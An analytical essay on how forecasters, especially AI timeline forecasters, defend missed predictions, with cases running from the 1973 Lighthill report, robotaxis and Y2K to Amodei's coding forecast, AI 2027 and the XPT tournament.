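In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government's research council that AI had not delivered what its supporters had promised. Funding fell, and British researchers, including Donald Michie of Edinburgh, blamed the report for holding back their field. The cuts were large and easy to document, but they were partly a consequence of earlier missed predictions, since Lighthill criticized the field because its results had been disappointing. The cuts can help explain why progress was slow after 1973, but not the slow progress that led to them.

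They also affected only one country. Michie had joined McCarthy's bet against the chess player David Levy. The program that lost the deciding match came from Northwestern University in Illinois, where British budgets had little effect.

Moravec said that AI researchers in the United States had promised too much to the Defense Department's research agency, and that when they fell short, they felt unable to promise less in their next funding proposal. Researchers who made such promises had good reason to expect that the agency would eventually lose patience.

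#### The pandemic and the regulators

In 2016 Ford said that it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service by 2021. In April 2020 the company moved the launch to 2022, citing business conditions and the need to study how COVID-19 would change customers' behavior. Ford couldn't have foreseen the pandemic in 2016. But in 2019 its chief executive, Jim Hackett, had already said that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. In October 2022 Ford announced the closure of Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system, and said that profitable autonomous vehicles at large scale were still a long way off. The pandemic may explain the one-year delay, but not Ford's failure to launch the service after that.

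The same shock would be a good excuse for a smaller miss. Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped its rides in Arizona in March 2020 because of the pandemic and opened its driverless service there to the general public in October. A forecaster who had expected that opening in the summer could reasonably blame the pandemic for the delay.

Musk blamed regulation for the missing robotaxis, and it counts in his favor that he said in 2019 that Tesla would not have approval everywhere. Regulation may have limited where Tesla could offer robotaxis, but the records suggest that it was not the main obstacle, because Tesla did not have a finished robotaxi in 2020. Texas had allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2017 without requiring a special state permit, so a car that was ready in 2020 could have operated there. Late that year, Tesla told California's vehicle regulator that its system still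 needed an attentive driver. When the company opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the passenger seat of each car to monitor it.

Outsiders can better judge each of these defenses by looking for someone who faced the same shock and succeeded anyway, or who avoided it and still failed. Waymo went through the same pandemic as Ford. Tesla could have avoided California's rules by going to Texas. Such comparisons are never perfect (Waymo, for example, had spent longer on the problem than Ford), but they provide evidence besides the forecaster's own account.

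### Conditions stated in advance

A forecaster who names a condition beforehand can't have invented it to explain a miss, but the condition still has to be clear enough for someone to tell whether it held. In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*. By the singularity he meant a point at which AI would start to transform the world extremely quickly. The title gives no amount of money or number of researchers that would count as really trying. When the ten years passed without a singularity, Goertzel could have replied that the world had not tried hard enough, and a critic could not have proved him wrong.

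Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, readers could not be sure whether its dates allowed for slowdowns from nontechnical causes, such as government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed no such slowdown.

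With the new condition, all the forecasters are at least answering the same question. It also separates knowledge of the technology from knowledge of politics, so if a law later stops a large training run, a missed date won't automatically count against the group's view of the technology. The group announced the condition before the dates arrived, when it didn't yet know whether the condition would be needed.

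The cost is that the forecast no longer says when anything will happen. To find that out, a reader has to add the chance of a slowdown. Suppose forecasters give a milestone a 50% chance by a certain date if progress is unrestricted. A reader thinks there is a 60% chance of no slowdown, and that with a slowdown the milestone would have only a 20% chance. The overall probability is:

(0.60 × 0.50) + (0.40 × 0.20) = 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38

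Someone who quotes the 50% as a plain forecast overstates the chance by 12 percentage points. It also becomes harder to compare dates with the group's older ones, since a date may move earlier partly because the forecaster has stopped allowing for slowdowns.

The condition also makes the forecast harder to refute. Progress never goes as fast as is technically feasible, because companies use some of their chips to serve customers, test models before releasing them, and lose time to bad management. If the condition is read strictly, the group could therefore excuse any miss. It is more reasonable to treat the condition as unmet only when progress is deliberately restricted, such as by a law or an agreement between companies to slow down. The group's model projects spending on computing power, so if investors lost interest in AI, it would be fair to conclude that the projection was wrong. A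 war that cut off the supply of chips would be harder to classify.

The forecast is still hard to test even when everyone agrees about what counts as a slowdown. Governments are more likely to step in if AI is advancing quickly, sometimes because forecasters warned them. The condition that no slowdown occurs is therefore most likely to fail when the theory is doing well. If critics score only the forecasts for which no slowdown occurred, their sample will have slower AI progress than average, and the forecasters will seem worse than they are. If critics instead let the forecasters estimate what would have happened without the slowdown, the forecasters will be judging their own close call.

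Forecasters can also allow for shocks they can't name. In August 2026 the group's model gave a 70% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030, and almost 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because the model might have left out unknown factors. Eli Lifland had made a similar adjustment in 2025. The group's earlier model gave December 2028 as the median date for a slightly stronger milestone, but he chose 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He later judged that his own date was better. If AI has still not fully automated coding in January 2030 and nobody has deliberately slowed it down, Halstead can't cite an unexpected technical obstacle as an excuse, because his 60% already allowed for one.

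## "The prediction prevented itself"

A self-negating prediction fails because people heard it, whereas an outside event such as a pandemic can upset a forecast that nobody has heard. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, wrote mainly about the reverse case, such as a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote, he called a prediction that changes people's behavior so much that it doesn't come true a "suicidal prophecy." Neither can happen in astronomy, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit.

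Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, notes that Merton's 1936 list of reasons why actions have unexpected results already included public predictions. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread this message, which helped workers organize, and their unions slowed the trend. A Marxist can say that the theory correctly described what happens when workers don't organize, but a critic can reply that a theory of history ought to cover how workers respond to hearing it.

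Forecasters need this defense only if they predicted the harm unconditionally. A conditional forecast, such as "This will happen unless we act," isn't wrong if people act and the harm doesn't happen.

A warning that stops an attack can look exactly like a false alarm. If a warning had foiled the September 11 plot, which Tetlock and Mellers discuss, it would have looked like one. Suppose an intelligence agency issues 100 warnings, 30 of them about real plots, and stops 20 of those plots. Attacks follow only ten warnings. Overseers who count the other 90 as false alarms will think the agency was right 10% of the time, when it was right 30% of the time. But if the agency claimed to have prevented 90 attacks, it would be claiming more than four times the 20 it stopped.

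Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which an agency that has missed an attack starts warning about weaker signs of danger. It then raises more false alarms, gets a reputation for crying wolf, and becomes more reluctant to warn, which makes it more likely to miss the next attack. Overseers who mistake prevented attacks for false alarms could make this cycle worse, because they would discourage the agency from warning just when its warnings were working.

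### What the defense has to show

For the defense to hold, four things must be true:

1. People who could prevent the outcome heard the warning.
2. They acted because of it.
3. Their action was strong enough to prevent the outcome.
4. The outcome would have happened if they had not acted.

If a forecaster thinks each of these claims is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the defense has only a 41% chance of being right (0.8⁴). Letters, budgets and laws can often show whether people heard a warning and responded to it. The last claim is harder to establish because it repeats the original prediction, so the forecaster can't just assume it.

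The fact that no harm occurred can't establish it either. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident that a danger is real. If it is real, harm is certain unless people prevent it. If it isn't, there will be no harm whatever they do. Bayes' rule gives the forecaster's confidence after the date passes quietly:

| Chance that the action would prevent a real danger | Confidence that the danger was real |
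|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 70% |

When a predicted harm doesn't happen, the forecaster can at best remain as confident as before. Any increase in confidence has to come from other evidence, such as what people found while preventing the harm. In August 2006, British police arrested a group of men planning to blow up airliners over the Atlantic. No bomb went off, but the police found bomb-making materials and videos in which the men explained their coming deaths, so there is little doubt that the danger was real.

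### The year-2000 bug

Many 20th-century computer programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s, programmers warned that this could disrupt payments, power supplies and transport. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong.

People clearly acted on the warning, since they had no other reason to check so much old code for dates. The fault was also real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of cash registers that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. In the first months of 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. These failures did harm, but they fell far short of the general breakdown some people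 had forecast.

If repairs prevented a breakdown, countries that made fewer should have had more trouble. In 1998 the research firm Gartner predicted that 15% of companies in the best-prepared countries, including the United States, would have a critical system fail, compared with 66% in the least prepared, including Russia. The US State Department was worried enough to let embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbors before the new year. Yet Russia, Italy and South Korea, which had all spent far less than the United States, had about as few serious problems.

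The simplest explanation is that the danger was exaggerated, as the Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 in *The Y2K Scare*. He thought most organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. He could also point to the United States, where an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing to prepare. Yet on the first working day of 2000, the government's Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number.

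The other explanation is that the countries that spent little were protected in other ways. The US Senate committee responsible for the issue thought repairs had worked, and put "Crisis Averted" in the title of its final report. Russia relied less on computers, so it had less to repair. Companies in Italy and South Korea used many of the same commercial programs as American companies, and the makers had already corrected them. Countries that started late could also copy methods that others had paid to develop. If so, the comparison understates what the repairs achieved, because other countries also benefited from American spending.

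This explanation fits the small businesses less well than Russia, because many of the businesses depended on computers. But most used ordinary commercial software, so they too may have benefited from other people's repairs. Nearly every rich country repaired the large systems that banks and tax offices had written for themselves, so there is no good comparison for those.

The defense is therefore reasonable for someone who predicted that banks would make serious errors in their accounts. It is much weaker for someone who predicted power cuts and paralysis in the countries that were behind on repairs, because those countries were still behind when the date arrived and their power stayed on.

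### Harms and capabilities

Almost everyone wanted to avoid computer failures in 2000, whereas companies spend enormous sums trying to achieve new AI capabilities. A forecast that AI will soon automate coding may frighten some people, but it could also attract investment that brings the milestone forward. Merton observed that when a prophecy causes its own fulfillment, the prophet will cite events as proof of having been right all along. An AI forecaster who explains a missed prediction by saying the warning slowed progress should also consider whether publicity helped bring about the predictions that came true.

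A capability forecast can still prevent itself if it persuades people to hold the technology back. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy but also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer toward a good future. In one of the scenario's two endings, people slow AI down. By July 2026 the group was campaigning for a slowdown, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted the plan, the group would have helped make its own dates wrong, and it could cite the laws and agreements that caused the delay.

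The defense would not work for the shortfall the AI Futures Project measured in 2025, because no leading company is known to have held back its research that year in response to the scenario.

Sometimes a capability arrives without the harm it was expected to cause. By 2024, for instance, anyone could use AI to make a convincing copy of a politician's voice, but it was still uncertain whether such copies would disrupt an election.

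### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated images, recordings or videos of things that never happened. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies weren't protecting people from false AI-generated content. Many researchers and officials gave similar warnings before 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held elections.

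In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, American regulators declared unsolicited calls using AI-generated voices illegal, and 20 technology companies signed an agreement to combat election deepfakes. People were clearly acting on the warnings, although the New Hampshire call also gave them a reason to act.

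Researchers then found less deception than many had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, counted 16 AI fakes that spread widely during the UK general election campaign. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

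These figures measure how common deepfakes were, not how much they mattered. A single recording released the night before a close vote could do more damage than many others combined. Fact-checkers also don't see most private messages. Still, a "mess" on the scale Schmidt described should have shown up in at least some of these counts.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, came close to saying that safeguards had prevented the predicted harm. He said the company's existing policies had been enough to reduce the risk, and that its image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the American election. Clegg was defending his company's policies, but a forecaster could cite the same figure to defend a missed prediction.

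Meta's refusals are weak evidence that the safeguards were necessary. Many of the requests may have been jokes, and anyone determined to make a fake could use another program. In August 2024, the social network X gave its paying users an image generator, part of the AI model Grok, that would depict the candidates with few restrictions. If Meta's refusals had been preventing serious harm, similar harm should have appeared on X. Users there made many fake pictures of the candidates, but the pictures caused no obvious disruption to the vote.

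Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that political misinformation was never mainly an AI problem. People can mislead voters with a crudely edited video or a real photo with a false caption, and voters who already want to believe a story don't need a sophisticated fake. If they are right, the predicted harm would have been small even without the new rules. This is less clear for fake phone calls, because regulators acted early and nobody knows how many people would otherwise have copied the New Hampshire call.

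### A six-week delay at Anthropic

Forecasters might later excuse a miss by pointing to the training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

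Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's median estimate of two to three days for the delay's effect on dangerous capabilities. A company can give up much of its lead without much effect on when AI becomes dangerous, particularly if its researchers keep working during the delay, as Anthropic's will.

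Suppose a forecaster predicts a dangerous capability for the end of 2027 and it arrives a year late. If the estimate is right, the delay explains two or three days of that year, less than 1% of the miss. Even if the full six weeks carried over to the final date, they would explain only about 12%.

A company can slow progress more by waiting before it uses each new model in its own research. Amodei suggested a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence.

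| Measure | What it delays | Modeled delay | Share of a one-year miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Less than 1% |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | 10% |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 35% |

A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock say the effect is still limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay an automated AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A forecaster whose prediction came true a month late could reasonably cite the 14-day wait if leading companies had kept to it. If the prediction came true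 a year late, even the 60-day version would leave most of the delay unexplained.

The two-to-three-day figure is uncertain. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and Amodei may extend the six-week pause "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says Anthropic is also moving researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. That could slow the company for longer than the pause itself.

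Another commenter asked whether the pause was real. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway, the announcement changed very little. The length of the delay also depends on other companies. Amodei argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it, which would make the total delay longer. But if rivals keep going and overtake Anthropic, dangerous capabilities could arrive almost as soon as they would have without the pause.

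Forecasters would also have to show that their warnings influenced the decision. Amodei writes that he has been working on AI's risks since 2016, so it would be hard to claim that a particular forecast persuaded him.

An estimate of when dangerous capabilities will arrive also leaves out how well protected they will be, which is what Amodei wanted the time to improve. Better security could prevent a theft without changing any capability date by more than a few days. So someone who had predicted that Anthropic's next model would be stolen could more plausibly argue that the prediction prevented itself than someone who had predicted an automated researcher. The argument would be even stronger if Anthropic's records showed that the new security had stopped an attempted theft.

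## "That is not what I predicted"

When reporters asked Geoffrey Hinton in 2025 about his forecast for radiologists, he said he had meant only the reading of images. He wasn't claiming that something had intervened or that the outcome had nearly happened. He was changing what he had predicted. Forecasters can change a prediction, or the standard for judging it, in several ways once the result is in:

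- They redefine the milestone, so that it covers more or less than people had thought.
- They say that it was a goal or a scenario, not a forecast.
- They blame the measure.
- They say that the error was the safer one to make.

Tetlock's list includes the claim that the forecaster erred on the safer side, which he calls "I made the right mistake." Redefining the milestone usually amounts to denying that the prediction failed, so it isn't strictly a belief-system defense, but it protects a theory just as well.

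Any of these replies can be right, because people do misquote forecasts and choose poor measures. One test is whether the forecaster would have accepted the new reading if the old one had favored them. Nobody can observe that, so the best evidence is what the forecaster said before the result was known.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

On March 10, 2025, the chair of a Council on Foreign Relations event asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic about AI and jobs. Amodei described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

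The six months ended on September 10, 2025. Amodei gave no probability for this forecast, though earlier in the talk he had said he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years. He also didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's code, and a caption in the same article dropped the "may" from his twelve-month forecast.

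In early September, a few days before the forecast's deadline, the technology news site The Information published a column called *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Its reporters had asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the lower figure agrees with a later survey of developers.

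In September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the prediction had come true "at least at some places." He called it a very weak criterion and said people had wrongly thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

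His complaint about the engineers is fair. In the original talk he said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, and that AI might make them more productive for a while. But he didn't limit the forecast to Anthropic in that talk.

He also told Patel that he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, though it had been eleven. He probably misremembered, but the error helped him, because a forecast made in May or June would not have expired until November or December, and AI's share of the code was rising quickly.

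*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, accepted the narrower reading and still judged the forecast wrong. It estimated that in October 2025 AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared code. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every script that someone ran once and threw away might bring the company-wide figure close to 90%, but few people would understand "the code" that way.

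Other measures produce very different figures. DX, a company that studies software teams, asks developers how much of their merged code AI wrote. Reock's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) and DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) report the averages. METR (2026) cites an estimate of the share of all commits (saved changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub that come from a single tool, Anthropic's Claude Code. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories of widely used open-source software and counts only commits that declare AI involvement.

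| Measure | Period | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines at Anthropic, estimated by Redwood Research | October 2025 | about 50% |
| Merged code, by developers' own estimates | late 2025 | 22% |
| The same survey | early 2026 | 27.4% |
| The same survey | April to June 2026 | 51.9% |
| GitHub commits by Claude Code | February 2026 | about 4% |
| Declared AI commits in critical open-source packages | August 2025 | 0.48% |
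| The same packages | July 2026 | 5.32% |

The last three rows are minimums, since many developers use other tools or don't mention using AI. Even so, no industry-wide measure was anywhere near 90% when the six months ended, and developers' own estimates were only a little over half by mid-2026.

Amodei could have made a better defense by saying that he had been early, and that the change was coming to Anthropic some months late and to everyone else later still. The record would have supported him. By January 2026 some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all their code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of them, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written none himself for more than two months. Redwood Research expected Anthropic as a whole to reach 90% between nine and 15 months after the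 forecast. Compared with four and a half months, the middle of Amodei's range, that is a slip factor of 2 to 3.3.

Suppose instead that the software industry had reached 90% by September 2025 while Anthropic, perhaps for security reasons, was still at 50%. Amodei would presumably have said his forecast had come true, and most people would have agreed. The narrower reading fails the test because he would have had no reason to adopt it if the industry's figures had been better.

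The miss itself was not very damaging. An author at Redwood Research read the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing. The author would have put the chance of a miss at a little more than twice that, so by Bayes' rule the miss should roughly halve the odds on Amodei's view relative to the author's. The author was more worried that Amodei had called the prediction true, because Anthropic had also forecast extremely powerful AI by early 2027 and might be just as slow to admit it if that forecast failed.

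### A goal or a scenario

In 2019 Elon Musk said he felt very confident *predicting* robotaxis for the following year. In late 2022, Tesla's lawyers responded to a lawsuit from customers who had paid for self-driving software by arguing that failing to reach a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud. That may be a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't make the forecast any more accurate, because Musk had said what he expected to happen and not just what he was trying to achieve.

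The status of *AI 2027* is harder to settle. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that its authors had pushed back their dates. *The Guardian* reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In a January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project replied that the authors had never been confident of 2027. It added that the reports had compared the scenario's date, which was the most likely single year (the mode), with a new figure that was the median.

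A forecast's most likely year (its mode) and its median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance passes 50%. A newspaper that compares the old mode of 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of 2030 will report a delay of three years. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said the most likely year had become 2028 or 2029, a delay of a year or two.

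The group conceded that the mistake was easy to make, because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. Some reporters had also mistaken the default result on its website for Kokotajlo's view, but that result used Lifland's assumptions. The group had noted this on the site, but it changed the default anyway.

Good evidence from before the result supports this defense. Kokotajlo had said in February 2025, two months before publication, that his median was 2028, and the scenario included several warnings about how uncertain its dates were. So the authors did not invent the distinction to excuse a miss.

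The scenario was still more than just one possible path among many. Lifland told Filan that on the most important points, such as when AI would become superhuman and how governments would respond, the team wrote what they thought most likely. He said the whole team saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. After Kokotajlo's median moved later, they kept the date, partly because changing it by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting.

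The scenario's smaller details should be judged differently. The AI systems had to be given some particular set of goals, for instance, and Lifland recalled thinking that the chosen set had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also said a good scenario should contain some unlikely events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out. Over two years, though, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. A critic who counts every strange detail as a failed prediction is misreading the scenario, but its authors can't claim much credit if one of those details comes true.

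Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median, and Lifland accepted that the title had drawn attention to the year. The complaint is reasonable, because most people will take a date in a title for a prediction. A blogger called titotal criticized the group's forecasting model. Lifland agreed with some of the objections, and the group made changes, but he rejected the argument that this kind of exercise has little value.

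How much credibility a forecaster should lose if 2027 passes without AGI depends on the probability they gave to AGI arriving that year. Suppose the forecaster said 20% and a skeptic said 2%. If AGI arrives in 2027, the odds that the forecaster's view is right rather than the skeptic's should rise tenfold. If it doesn't, those odds should fall by less than a fifth (0.80 ÷ 0.98 = 0.82). The forecaster can fairly say that a miss should only slightly lower their credibility, as long as they don't treat a hit as proof that they knew the year.

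### Blaming the measure

The AI Futures Project's largest error was about public attention to AI, and in August 2026 the group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. AI seemed a much bigger topic than a year earlier, but the survey the group relied on showed no increase. The group still counted the miss in its grade, so this is a mild version of the defense.

Other forecasters made a similar error in a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, where 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. This is a demanding measure of concern about AI, because someone can worry a great deal about AI and still name the cost of living.

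But forecasters knew the question's wording when they gave their numbers. Some of those who predicted more than 5% had expected AI to take people's jobs and make safety a public concern, and Epoch AI judged that neither had really happened. They were wrong about what would happen, and a better survey question would not have corrected that. Probably no one would have criticized the question if the result had been 2%.

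The same survey shows how to check whether a measure is to blame. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters had two possible excuses:

- **They might have misread the question.** Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue projected over a year, and some people may have forecast total revenue for 2025. But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine referred clearly to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.
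- **The survey gave them an old starting figure.** It said $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, when the figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

The second excuse is partly valid. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, and 3.4 times the correct starting figure is about $22 billion. The outdated number can therefore explain roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from faster growth than the forecasters had expected.

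Sometimes a forecast can't be scored because the measure it relied on no longer exists. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the question has no answer and no forecaster can claim to have been right.

### The safer mistake

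Forecasters who use the "right mistake" defense concede that their forecast was wrong but argue that the opposite error would have been worse. They should have said so beforehand and considered the harm each error could do.

The Iraq hawks whom Tetlock described only partly meet this standard. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, said there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Iraq could have a nuclear weapon, but that Americans should not wait for proof in the form of a mushroom cloud. She was warning, before the invasion, of the harm that could come from underestimating the danger. A few weeks earlier, however, Vice President Dick Cheney had said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which was a claim of certainty rather than an argument for precaution. Neither gave comparable weight to the harm of invading a country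 that had no such weapons.

The closest parallel among AI forecasters is the AI Futures Project's statement that superintelligence might come soon, so people should prepare for it. The group says it also believed this in April 2025. This argument is about what to do, and people can make it without exaggerating a probability.

Suppose that preparing for early superintelligence would cost $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm if superintelligence did arrive early. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is above 5%. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 20% has no need to say 60%, because the advice is the same either way. Exaggerating changes the advice only if the forecaster's true estimate is below 5%, and in that case the preparations cost more than they are worth by the forecaster's own figures. A forecaster might exaggerate because they think the audience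 cares too little about the harm, but that replaces the audience's judgment with the forecaster's without telling them.

Predicting too early, the supposedly safe error, can also do harm. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk of catastrophe depends partly on people trusting what the company says about AI's capabilities. If its forecasts are repeatedly too early, officials may take a correct warning less seriously.

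Forecasters also tend to use this defense only after a miss. When an alarming forecast comes true, they rarely say that they raised the number to be safe and so don't deserve full credit.

### Milestones that came early

People who expected slow progress have had to explain misses too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and nearer-term events. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other subjects.

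One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to this outcome and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
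| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A superforecaster could fairly say of any one row that unlikely things sometimes happen, but that defense is harder to accept for four surprises in the same direction. The surprises aren't independent, because one period of fast progress would raise every score, so multiplying their probabilities would exaggerate the error. The superforecasters more likely made one large mistake, about the speed of AI progress, than four separate ones.

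Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions that had answers. Superforecasters may have done badly on AI because they expected things to change slowly, an assumption that works well for many questions about politics. On the tournament's questions as a whole, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

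The institute's summary doesn't report how the participants explained their errors, so it has no equivalent of Tetlock's interviews. It does report that accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. Participants who had been wrong about the olympiad could cite this as a reason to keep their views about the end of the century.

Lifland's response to an earlier surprise is an example of a concession. In 2021 his median for transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) was around 2060, partly because he thought people working on AI safety tended to expect it too soon. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He raised his probability of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, and moved his median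 to around 2050.

### When raising the bar is fair

When a milestone arrives earlier than skeptics predicted, they can also say that it meant less than people thought. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat every human at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't.

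Hofstadter had made his standard stricter, but with good reason. Deep Blue could only play chess, which was direct evidence that a machine could pass the test without having the ability the test was supposed to show. He also admitted that his earlier view of chess had been wrong. A skeptic who treats a test as important for years and then says it never mattered has a weaker argument.

Someone who decides that passing a test proves nothing about intelligence should stop citing earlier machines' failures on that test as evidence that AI is unintelligent. Failing a test can be somewhat stronger evidence than passing it, as with an easy exam, but a skeptic who thinks so should say it before the machine passes.

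Some participants in the 2022 tournament effectively distinguished between two AI milestones in advance. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares their answers to two questions. The first asked when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person, expert questions in many fields, programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learning an old video game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060. The second, from a survey after the tournament, asked about AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or transform the economy as much as that would. The superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. If a system passes all four tests, they can deny that it is AGI without changing their standard after the fact, because they had already put the two milestones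 far apart.

Their answers were not always consistent, though. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed with a statement that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Some seem to have used a looser idea of AGI for the second question. A forecaster with two definitions could later choose whichever one fits the result.

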